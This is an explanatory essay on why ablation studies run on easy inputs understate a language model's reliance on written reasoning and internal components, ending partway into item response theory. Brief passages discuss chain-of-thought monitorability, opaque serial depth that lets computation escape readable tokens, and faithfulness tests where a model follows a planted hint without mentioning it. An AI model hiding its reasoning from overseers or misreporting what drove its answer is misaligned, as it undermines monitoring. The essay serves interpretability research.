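# Why ablation studies on easy inputs understate a model's reliance on intermediate computation

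## Ablation studies and intermediate computation

In an ablation study, researchers remove or damage one part of a system and measure how much worse the system performs. In a language model, the part may be a piece of the network or some of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A large drop in the score suggests that the model needed the part. A small drop is harder to interpret, largely because its size depends on how difficult the test questions are.

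A model might use written steps to answer two questions. It adds 7 and 5 with one line of working, and adds sixteen three-digit numbers by keeping a running total over fifteen lines. If we delete the steps and make the model answer at once, it still gets 12 for the first question, because it could produce that answer without any working, but it almost certainly gets the long sum wrong.

Measurements on shorter sums are consistent with this. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) had Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, add three-digit numbers with no written working. It got 99.2% of the sums right with two numbers, 59.5% with four and 0.9% with eleven, the most they tried. They attribute much of the error to carries. A model writes the leading digit first, and the models they tested seem to consider only the next digit when estimating the carry. Writing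 a running total avoids most of this problem by splitting the long sum into fifteen sums of two numbers. If each were right 99.2% of the time, all fifteen would be right about 89% of the time, though this is a rough figure because the running total soon exceeds three digits.

Large models have this limit too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, added two numbers poorly once the numbers were long enough. Many of the errors occurred on borderline carries, roughly independently of one another. If each of *n* such carries goes wrong with probability *p*, the sum is correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so an error rate too low to notice on short sums can still make long ones wrong.

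### Layers, activations and written steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and editing the internals of these networks, describes the standard design. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and copies information from them to the current position. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

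Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the heads' outputs are added together, an ablation can remove one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place, although every later layer then computes from an altered input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack of layers, ending in a probability for each possible next token.

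A forward pass has the same number of layers however hard the question is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this fact. A longer input makes the computation wider, because more positions are processed in parallel, but no deeper. The depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back as input, so writing *T* tokens lets information go through *T* passes in sequence. The text a model writes this way before its final answer is its chain of thought (CoT). Like the activations, it is intermediate computation, because it holds partial results between the question and the answer.

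He and colleagues prove, for a formal model of transformers, that when an experimenter replaces the chain with something that does not depend on its content, accuracy can be no higher than the best that a circuit of fixed depth could reach on the task. The minimum loss therefore depends on the task, and it is zero where such a circuit can answer every question. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

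Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, shows that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the task, even within a single model, Qwen-2.5-32B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's accuracy without written reasoning was 54.2% on one-step problems and 7.1% on problems of seven or more steps. With a chain of thought, it rose to 97.9% and 92.9%. The last group held only 14 problems, but the gain was also large on the 294 problems of four to six steps, from 18.0% to 91.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a chain of thought raised accuracy only from 94.5% to 95.2%. Kurtulush warns that the model may have seen those questions in training. Either way, an ablation on ARC alone would have suggested that written reasoning does almost nothing for this model.

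### Kinds of ablation

The usual ablations of internal components differ in what they substitute for the original activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish three common choices. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces them with the same component's activations on another input. If the two inputs differ in a single fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the experiment tests whether the component handles that fact. Other studies remove more of the model, either by deleting a whole layer, so that the residual stream passes by unchanged, or by setting a share of the weights to zero.

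The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component as a gap in performance:

Δ = average loss without the component − average loss with it

Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's value deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant increased the loss by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation did and 33.0% as much as mean ablation did. Most of the damage from zero and mean ablation therefore came from false information, which means an ablation can overstate a model's reliance on a component as well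 as understate it.

Written reasoning offers its own set of interventions. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used four of them:

- keeping only the first third of the chain;
- replacing every character with a dot;
- swapping one word for its antonym;
- rewriting the first three quarters and letting the model finish.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupt one step, remove everything after it and make the model continue from the error. The model may still reach the right answer (bypass, which here includes openly correcting the error) or follow the error to a wrong answer (error propagation).

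The simplest way to remove a model's reasoning is to ask for the answer alone, but models often reason anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers also tried a stricter method, in which they began the answer themselves and stopped the model a few words later. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought on competition mathematics when compared with requested answers, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. On the mathematics benchmarks, models also wrote at length more often when the question was harder. Asking for the answer alone therefore tends to leave the reasoning in place on the questions where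 removing it would probably lower accuracy most.

Filler text can also affect a model's performance. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when meaningless filler came before the answer. This is compatible with the theory of He and colleagues, since filler gives the network more positions to compute in without making the computation deeper. Replacing a model's reasoning with dots therefore removes the content of the reasoning, but still leaves the model more positions to compute in than it would have if it answered immediately.

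### What an ablation can show

When a model answers an item correctly but fails after one of its parts is ablated, the result supports only the claim that the model needed that part, or at least needed it undisturbed, to produce that output on that input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such experiments as tests of necessity. Testing whether a part is sufficient requires restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run. They also stress that the findings hold for the prompts in the experiment and are not evidence about behaviour outside them.

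Reliance here means the degree to which the model's answer on a single item depends on the ablated part. Claims about reliance, however, usually concern the whole model. Researchers ablate a part, find that the average change in score across a dataset is small, and infer that the model does not rely on that part.

One known weakness of this inference, unrelated to difficulty, is that some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The ablated head then looks unimportant, even on a single item where the model normally relies on it. The other weakness is that averaging pools items where the model needed the ablated part with items where it did not.

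### Reliance, faithfulness and decodability

Reliance is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether written reasoning accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A model that writes "I know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12" may be describing its own process correctly, even though deleting the sentence would not change the answer. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers plant a hint in the question, and the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Resck and colleagues note that such a chain can still drive the answer even though it omits what influenced the model.

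The literature does not consistently distinguish faithfulness from reliance. Resck and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the drop in a model's confidence after an intervention on its reasoning chain, which measures reliance. Jia and Mu call reasoning "load-bearing" when it constrains the answer, and treat full faithfulness as a separate question that their method does not settle.

Information is decodable if it can be read from a model's activations. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier called a probe. Both *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) repeat a warning from earlier work on probes that an accurate probe does not establish that the model uses the decoded information.

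Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published training checkpoints. Probes trained on the model's activations recovered the carries. Dalton then tried to flip a carry inside the network to see whether the answer changed accordingly. On 64 test pairs, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for an early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final model. Directly replacing the activations never produced it. These failures do not prove that the model ignores the carries, and Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

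In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) more directly compared what a probe reads with what the model uses. They split the activations read by a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing a larger set of such features flipped up to 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. What a probe reads is therefore a weak guide to what the model uses.

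### The narrower question

In Jia and Mu's tests of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the average effect of corrupting a step hid large differences between datasets. Over 21,238 continuations, a corrupted step led the model to a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, where the model normally gets 86.5% of the questions right. It was 22.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (74.8% right), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9% right). The type of error also differed between the datasets, so they tested the missing combinations of error type and dataset. Verbal errors on GSM8K still misled the model only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time.

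A researcher who used only GSM8K would have correctly found that corrupting a step rarely changes Gemma's answers to those problems, but would be wrong to conclude that Gemma does not rely on its written reasoning. An average over easy items measures only how far the score falls on that mix of items. People who run ablations mostly want to know whether the model needs the ablated part at all, and if so, on which items.

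A small average effect does not always hide a large effect on some items. The model may not use the ablated part on any item, and only tests on harder items can distinguish the two cases. Reliance also depends on more than how unsure the model is. Resck and colleagues gave four models the same knowledge questions in several languages. A one-word mistake in the reasoning changed 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language in which the models know much less, although only about a third of the Yoruba responses were usable. This is consistent with models relying on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. Within a single language, however, the models' less confident answers depended on the reasoning no more than their other answers did.

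## Why averages and easy inputs hide a loss

Every ablation study computes an effect for each item by subtracting the score without the part from the score with it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this per-item effect is 1, 0 or −1, and the average effect is its mean over the dataset. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) similarly measures the importance of a predictive model's input features by the mean rise in loss after scrambling a feature.

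The mean does not show where the effect falls. Suppose we sort the items into strata by difficulty. Then

average effect = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + …

where *w* is a stratum's share of the items and *E* is the average effect within it. The effects depend on the model and the ablation, but the shares depend only on which items someone chose to put in the dataset.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 800 easy for the model and 200 hard. An ablation lowers accuracy from 99% to 98% on the easy items and from 70% to 20% on the hard ones. The average drop is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 points. If only 5% of the items were hard, the same ablation would lower average accuracy by 3.45 points, though accuracy on the hard items would still fall by 50 points.

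| Share of hard items | Accuracy with the part | Accuracy without it | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 97.55% | 94.1% | 3.45 |
| 20% | 93.2% | 82.4% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 59.0% | 25.5 |

The mix of easy and hard items can even change which of two parts looks more important. If removing a second part lowers the score by 3 points on easy items and 5 on hard ones, that part looks much less important than the first when 20% of the items are hard (an average drop of 3.4 points against 10.8). When only 2% are hard, the second part looks more important (3.04 against 1.98), although the model can do most of the hard items without it.

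A mean with a narrow confidence interval can still hide a large loss in one stratum. The interval Merrick gives for the mean shrinks as the dataset grows, but the gap between a 1-point loss in one stratum and a 50-point loss in another does not. Reporting each stratum separately removes the dependence on the mix of strata, but each estimate then has more sampling error.

### Four types of item

With right-or-wrong scoring, every item falls into one of four types:

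| | Right without the computation | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the computation** | right either way | needing |
| **Wrong with it** | harmed | wrong either way |

A harmed item is one the model gets right only after the ablation, for example because its written reasoning talked it out of a correct first guess. Accuracy with the computation is the share of items that are right either way plus the needing share. Accuracy without it is the share that are right either way plus the harmed share. Subtracting one from the other gives

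average effect = needing share − harmed share

so an average effect of zero is compatible with a model that needs the computation on a third of the items, provided the computation harms another third. Causal inference has a name for the needing share. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) it is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, meaning the probability that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

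Cancellation on this scale happens in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals item by item, across 1,707 model-task pairings. The compression stored the weights at lower precision, which slightly damages the whole network. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12%. In 145 pairings the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 17.17% changed from wrong to right. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely on a test that small.

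Changing what a model reads can also cause losses that an average hides. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) examines systems that shorten retrieved documents before a model answers from them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, shortening made 35.7% of the answers that had been right with the full text wrong. It also corrected wrong answers in 19.1% of all cases. If the models had been right 53.5% of the time with the full text, these changes would have cancelled out and left average accuracy the same.

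*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains why damaging a model can correct some of its answers. Models tend to be closer to choosing a different answer when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. On MMLU, quantizing Llama-2-70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When there are four options, a third or somewhat more of the changed wrong answers become correct.

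Some items that appear to need the ablated part do so only by accident. If the model was nearly undecided on an item, any disturbance can flip its answer, whether or not the ablated part was involved. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that receive stored memories as extra input. Memories given to randomly chosen tasks helped about as often as they harmed, and the paper treats that rate as the effect of inserting anything at all. The equivalent control in an ablation study is to remove a random part of the same size, count the items that flip, and treat only the number above that count as reliance.

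### What two accuracies leave open

Many studies report only the two accuracies. Call them *p* with the computation and *q* without it. The share of items that are right both times must lie between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*), a standard result that *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) applies to treatments with a yes-or-no outcome. The needing share is *p* minus this overlap, so

max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ needing share ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)

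Suppose a model scores 60% with its written reasoning and 58% without it. The share of items that need the reasoning could be as low as 2%, if removing it makes 2% of the answers wrong and corrects none, or as high as 42%, if removing it makes 42% wrong and corrects 40%. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), such bounds are reached only under extreme conditions. Here the low end requires that the reasoning harms no item, and the high end requires that no item is wrong both times, which are both unlikely. The true share is probably somewhere in between, but the two accuracies aren't enough to determine it.

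Accuracies for separate strata narrow the range. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a paper on diet drinks and body weight, writes the same bounds as weighted sums over strata. Suppose the 60% and 58% are averages over two halves of a dataset, and the ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% on one half and raises it from 40% to 66% on the other. At least 30% of the first half, or 15% of all items, must then be needing items. The upper bound stays at 42%.

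In medicine this uncertainty is hard to remove, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, and even a randomised trial gives only the average for each group. With a language model, researchers can run the same test with and without the intermediate computation and count the items the model gets right only with it. If the model samples its answers at random, they need several runs per condition, because an item it gets right half the time in both conditions would seem to need the computation in a quarter of single comparisons.

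Readers can do this count only if someone releases the paired results. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with per-item outputs for the relevant tasks.

### Three reasons an easy item survives

Paired results identify the items that survive an ablation, but there are at least three possible explanations for each survival:

- the model did not use the part on that item;
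- another route replaced it;
- the model used the part, but its margin absorbed the loss.

The model did not use the line of working for 7 + 5, so removing it has no effect on that item. It would be a mistake to extend this finding to other items.

Backup heads are one such replacement route inside networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole layers can compensate in the same way, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete repair of many attention heads in the later layers of several models.

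Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2-small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

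Whether the backups switch on is now in dispute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied true-or-false judgements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect, and many later units counteracted those neurons even when the model was intact. When the researchers weakened the neurons' signal in steps, the opposition shrank in proportion. A backup that switches on would have stayed flat up to some point and then risen. Of the 81 units they could test, 52 behaved as counterweights of this kind. On the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the pattern were also counterweights. Under either explanation, the ablated part mattered in the intact model, and the score fell by less than the part had contributed.

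### How a margin absorbs a loss

A model scores each possible answer with a number called a logit. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. With two options and a margin of *m*, the probability of the right answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*))

Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 2 on every item:

| Item | Margin before and after | Probability of the right answer | Top answer |
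|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | stays right |
| Hard | 1 → −1 | 0.73 → 0.27 | becomes wrong |

The part contributed the same amount to both answers, but accuracy shows no loss on the easy item and a complete loss on the hard one. Probability is only slightly better as a measure, falling by under 2 points on the easy item and 46 on the hard one. More generally, an ablation that lowers every margin by 2 makes the model wrong on exactly those items whose margin was between 0 and 2. The fall in accuracy therefore depends on how many items lie in that range as well as on how much the part contributed.

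Heimersheim and Nanda likewise point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The distortion becomes extreme near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 logits, far more than the 2 that turned the hard item from right to wrong.

The choice of score has changed conclusions in practice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about a subject. The last token of the subject's name stood out far more when measured by probability than by the difference in logits.

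Margins probably also explain some of the differences between datasets. Dutta and colleagues found that low-margin answers changed most often, and that fewer answers changed on easier benchmarks. Under one 4-bit method, 8% to 16% of answers flipped between right and wrong on MMLU, but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that influenced both the truth probe and the model's answers, the share of answers that flipped ranged from 24% for statements about translation to none in two of the twelve categories. They suggest that the model's margins in those two categories were too large for a small ablation to overcome.

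The table assumes that the ablation lowers every item's margin by the same 2 logits, but real ablations may not. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing an activation with zero or with its average disturbs some prompts more than others. Relative to the signal, the disturbance is largest on prompts where the signal was already weak. A larger drop in accuracy on hard items can therefore reflect a stronger disturbance as well as a smaller margin.

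### Telling the reasons apart

Only the absorbed loss is due entirely to the choice of score. The ablation weakened the model's preference for the right answer, and measuring margins instead of accuracy is enough to reveal this. If the model never used the part, a better score will still correctly show no effect. If another route replaced the part, a better score may find some leftover loss but not the rest, because the other route made up for it. To see the part's full contribution, the researcher has to block the other route too.

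| Why the answer survived | Margin after removing the part | After removing the likely replacements too |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | unchanged | only the replacements' own effects |
| Replaced | falls a little | falls by more than the separate effects combined |
| Absorbed by the margin | falls clearly | falls by about the separate effects combined |

If a model compensates for a deleted or corrupted step in its written reasoning, it probably does so by writing new reasoning after that step. An experimenter can prevent this by making the model answer immediately.

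These tests need controls because any large enough ablation damages a model. A bigger loss from removing more heads therefore proves little unless it exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage. Their method ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time when they removed the right three heads, but only about 40% of the time when they removed the matched sets. The backups were therefore specific to the heads they replaced.

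Failing to find a replacement is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researcher may have removed the wrong candidates. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact model.

Margins can also overstate a model's reliance on the ablated part. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage that pushes a model towards uniform guessing also changes the difference in logits. If an ablation shrinks every margin by a third, the easy item in the example loses 2 logits and the hard item loses a third of a logit, even though the ablated part may have had no particular role in either answer. Comparing the result with the effect of removing a random part helps here too.

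### Why long computations need written tokens

The transformer's design gives some reason to expect hard tasks to include items that require written reasoning, even where easy tests find almost none. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this argument on the fact that a transformer can gain depth beyond its layers only by writing a token and reading it back. A chain of dependent steps too long for the model's layers must therefore pass through written tokens at some point.

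Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into operations on at most two numbers, then count the operations in the longest chain that does not pass through a readable token. Adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* operations, because the additions can happen in pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations long, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this limit.

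Like the proof by He and colleagues, the argument implies a loss only when a task needs more serial steps than one forward pass allows and the model has no shortcut or memorised answer. Finding no loss on easy items is therefore not evidence against the argument.

It does not show where the boundary lies for any particular task. Adding sixteen numbers one at a time takes fifteen sequential steps, but adding them in pairs takes four rounds, which a network of modest depth could in principle complete in a single pass. If a model fails at such a sum without writing out its steps, the way it learned to add is a more likely cause than a lack of depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give only upper bounds on depth, and they acknowledge that real networks are often far less efficient than theory allows. Difficulty also differs from serial depth, since a question about an obscure fact can be very hard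 and still need hardly any steps.

The argument also leaves open how much of the written text matters. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from the habit of doing so. A model may write ten lines when it needs two, or none. They point out that existing faithfulness tests do not separate the two and typically use simple question answering, where habit probably accounts for most of the text. The argument guarantees only that the tokens carry some information the model uses. People may not be able to understand that information, and other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network. The argument implies nothing about any particular attention head or layer.

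Finally, how much serial work a model can do out of sight depends on its architecture. A model that passes its internal vectors from one step to the next without turning them into words can do long serial work that nobody can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open models and mostly follows the number of layers, but that passing vectors between steps could raise it greatly. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, could also raise it.

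*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and refines it over up to 48 steps. Its depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, but 1.1 times if they count as readable.

Outsiders often cannot check how deep commercial models are. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. An ablation result from an older model may therefore overstate how much a newer one needs its written reasoning.

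### Items the model fails anyway

Making a test harder helps only up to a point, because an item that the model gets wrong even with the computation intact cannot show a loss of accuracy. Suppose the 200 hard items in the first example were so hard that the model got 3% of them right with the computation and 1% without it. The average drop would be 1.2 points, about the same as on a test with no hard items. A researcher might conclude that the model does not rely on the computation even for hard problems, but the model got too few of the hard items right for the test to show whether it does.

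This floor limits the measurement more than the ceiling does. Accuracy that starts at 99% can fall to zero, so a small drop means that most answers stayed correct. A small drop from 3% doesn't show this, because accuracy can fall by at most 3 points whatever the ablation does.

The floor also distorts comparisons between strata. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, the tasks on which a memory had a real bearing also had the lowest accuracy before the agent received it. On those tasks, a memory had the fewest chances to turn a right answer wrong, so the paper concludes that flip rates are not comparable across strata. Counting losses only among items that were right beforehand corrects for the number of chances, but not for differences in margin. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that, by this count, mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously right answers to a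 set of factual questions wrong, while standard metrics suggested minimal degradation.

Margins can still show a loss on some items the model fails. If an ablation moves the margin from −4 to −6, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.018 to 0.002, though the answer is wrong both times. But when the model has no working method for solving the problem, the margin may not move, because there was no useful computation to remove. Ablations are most informative on items that the model usually gets right with the computation and might get wrong without it.

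## Measuring how hard an item is for the model

A researcher who reports an ablation by stratum needs to know how hard each item is for the model under test. Several measures of this difficulty exist, and some require far more resources than others.

| Measure | What it takes for each item |
|---|---|
| Benchmark name or human label | nothing beyond the dataset |
| Accuracy over repeated samples | many full answers from the model |
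| No-CoT accuracy | many very short answers |
| Shortest sufficient prefix | one full answer, plus a forced short answer after every step |
| Calibration across models | answers from many models, sometimes already public |
| Generated task | a program that writes questions and their right answers |

Each measure can put items in the wrong stratum, and careless use of some can create an effect where none exists.

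### Benchmark names and human labels

Grouping items by benchmark takes no extra work, but a benchmark's name is a poor label for difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights over levels of difficulty. It points out that easy questions can dominate the average, and that a model can improve greatly within a range of difficulty the benchmark barely covers while its score hardly moves. An ablation can likewise hurt performance in that range with little effect on the score.

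Differences within one benchmark can be as large as differences between benchmarks. Every MMLU question has four choices, but Jia and Mu found that the share of corrupted steps that led Gemma-2-9B-IT to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The share in the hardest MMLU subjects exceeded the average for BIG-Bench Hard, nominally the harder benchmark.

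Human labels are finer, but they describe what people find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, then compared the resulting order with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and question length. Most rank correlations (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) were weak, and some were negative.

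A difficulty label that works on one dataset may be useless on another. The number of reasoning steps did comparatively well on GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.49, which gives some support to Kurtulush's grouping of those problems by steps. On the harder MATH dataset, its correlation was −0.08. Answer length did best on MATH, at 0.56, but its correlation was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

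### Accuracy over repeated samples

A more direct method is to ask the model the same question many times and record the share of right answers. If the true share is *p* and the researcher draws *k* answers, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

For an item the model gets right half the time, this is 18 percentage points with 8 answers and 4.4 with 128.

Many studies use one answer per item and set the model to always pick the most likely next token. The answer can still change between runs, although this setting should keep it the same. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems with this setting, and 15 of the results switched between right and wrong. On one problem, the model's accuracy over 128 samples was 89.8% both times, but its single answer went from right to wrong. Much of the instability came from the server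 processing many requests together. In a separate test, sending them one at a time reduced the switches from 16 to 4.

Repeated sampling solves most of this problem but is expensive. Of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, 18.9% switched when the researchers relied on single answers, but only 0.8% switched when they used 128 samples per problem and ignored small movements around 50%. Measuring those problems at four points in training took about 600,000 answers for each training method, and three such runs cost $1,465.

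If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Some failures also have little to do with difficulty. At the start of training, about 16.5% of the answers to the 1,163 problems reached the length limit before giving a final answer, and Xu and colleagues counted them as wrong. A tight limit will make problems that need long answers look harder than they are.

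A more basic weakness is that high accuracy with reasoning can mean either that the item is easy or that the reasoning works well, so it does not show how much the reasoning contributed. For example, this measure rates the sum of sixteen numbers as fairly easy because the model usually gets it right by keeping a running total.

The measure is better at finding items that are too hard to be informative. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost every length of reasoning, and stayed low on the hardest. Length mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time, where accuracy fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer than usual. The lengths varied naturally, so these results do not show what removing the reasoning would do, but they are consistent with ablations being most informative in the middle stratum.

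Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's accuracy on a whole task or subject. They acknowledge that this mixes the task's inherent difficulty with the model's competence. That mixture is appropriate for judging one model's reliance, because the same arithmetic problem can be trivial for one model and impossible for another. A bigger problem is that subjects differ in other ways that could affect reliance, such as how often their content appeared in the training data.

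### No-CoT accuracy

No-CoT accuracy is how often a model answers an item correctly without writing out any reasoning first. It is the most relevant measure for ablations of written reasoning, since a model that is reliably right without that reasoning does not need it on that item. Measuring it also takes little compute, because each answer is only a few tokens long.

The model must answer at once, though, and asking it to does not ensure that it will. Ariel and colleagues found that on MATH-500 questions that models answered at length despite such a request, the models were right 38.0% of the time. When forced to answer the same questions at once, they were right only 17.7% of the time. A researcher who relied on the request would have counted many items as solvable without reasoning when they were not.

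The prompt's wording also matters. Without an instruction about showing working, every model answered GSM8K questions at length. But the accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings.

One of the 29 models responded unusually when the researchers forced an answer by starting its reply, so a wrong forced answer may sometimes result from the format. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so a researcher can get an immediate answer from them only by asking for one or by starting the reply.

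Multiple-choice questions add noise from guessing. With four options, random guessing gives a baseline accuracy of 25%, so a single right answer is weak evidence that the model can solve the item.

### The shortest reasoning that suffices

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measure how little of its reasoning a model needs to answer correctly, rather than removing all of it. They split the reasoning into steps at the line breaks and force an answer before the first step and after each one. An item's difficulty is the number of steps in the shortest opening stretch, or prefix, that yields the right answer. If no prefix does, the difficulty is undefined.

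The researchers tested models that reason about images and text. On the questions the models solved, the shortest sufficient prefix was often zero steps long, but the models kept writing anyway. On a set of visual mathematics problems, one model, R1-VL, wrote an average of 45 steps, while the shortest sufficient prefix averaged 25. The 25-step average is inflated because the researchers counted the full length of every attempt that never reached the right answer.

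The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how much reasoning it needed, though very large differences can be informative. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes each decision in a single pass. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on items that need fewer than 250 tokens of thinking to 50% on items that need more than 4,000, while a model that could think first stayed above 94%. Almost all of the gap came from one source of questions, which involved applying policies, dates and rules with several steps, so the token count may partly reflect the type of question.

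Using the first success to measure difficulty tends to make items look too easy. If a model has no idea which of four options is right and guesses afresh after each of ten steps, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Successive guesses are rarely independent, so the real problem is smaller. Caldarella and colleagues also argue that luck is not the main explanation for early right answers. Lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice, but models reached a right answer and then lost it on 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 24% of free-form ones. Still, one trace and one forced answer per step give only a rough estimate. Requiring several right answers at the same prefix would be safer but would take several times as much compute.

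A researcher can also use the forced answers as the outcome of an ablation that cuts the reasoning short, but then needs another measure to sort the items by difficulty.

### Calibrating items across many models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In the simplest version, which Kordi and colleagues use,

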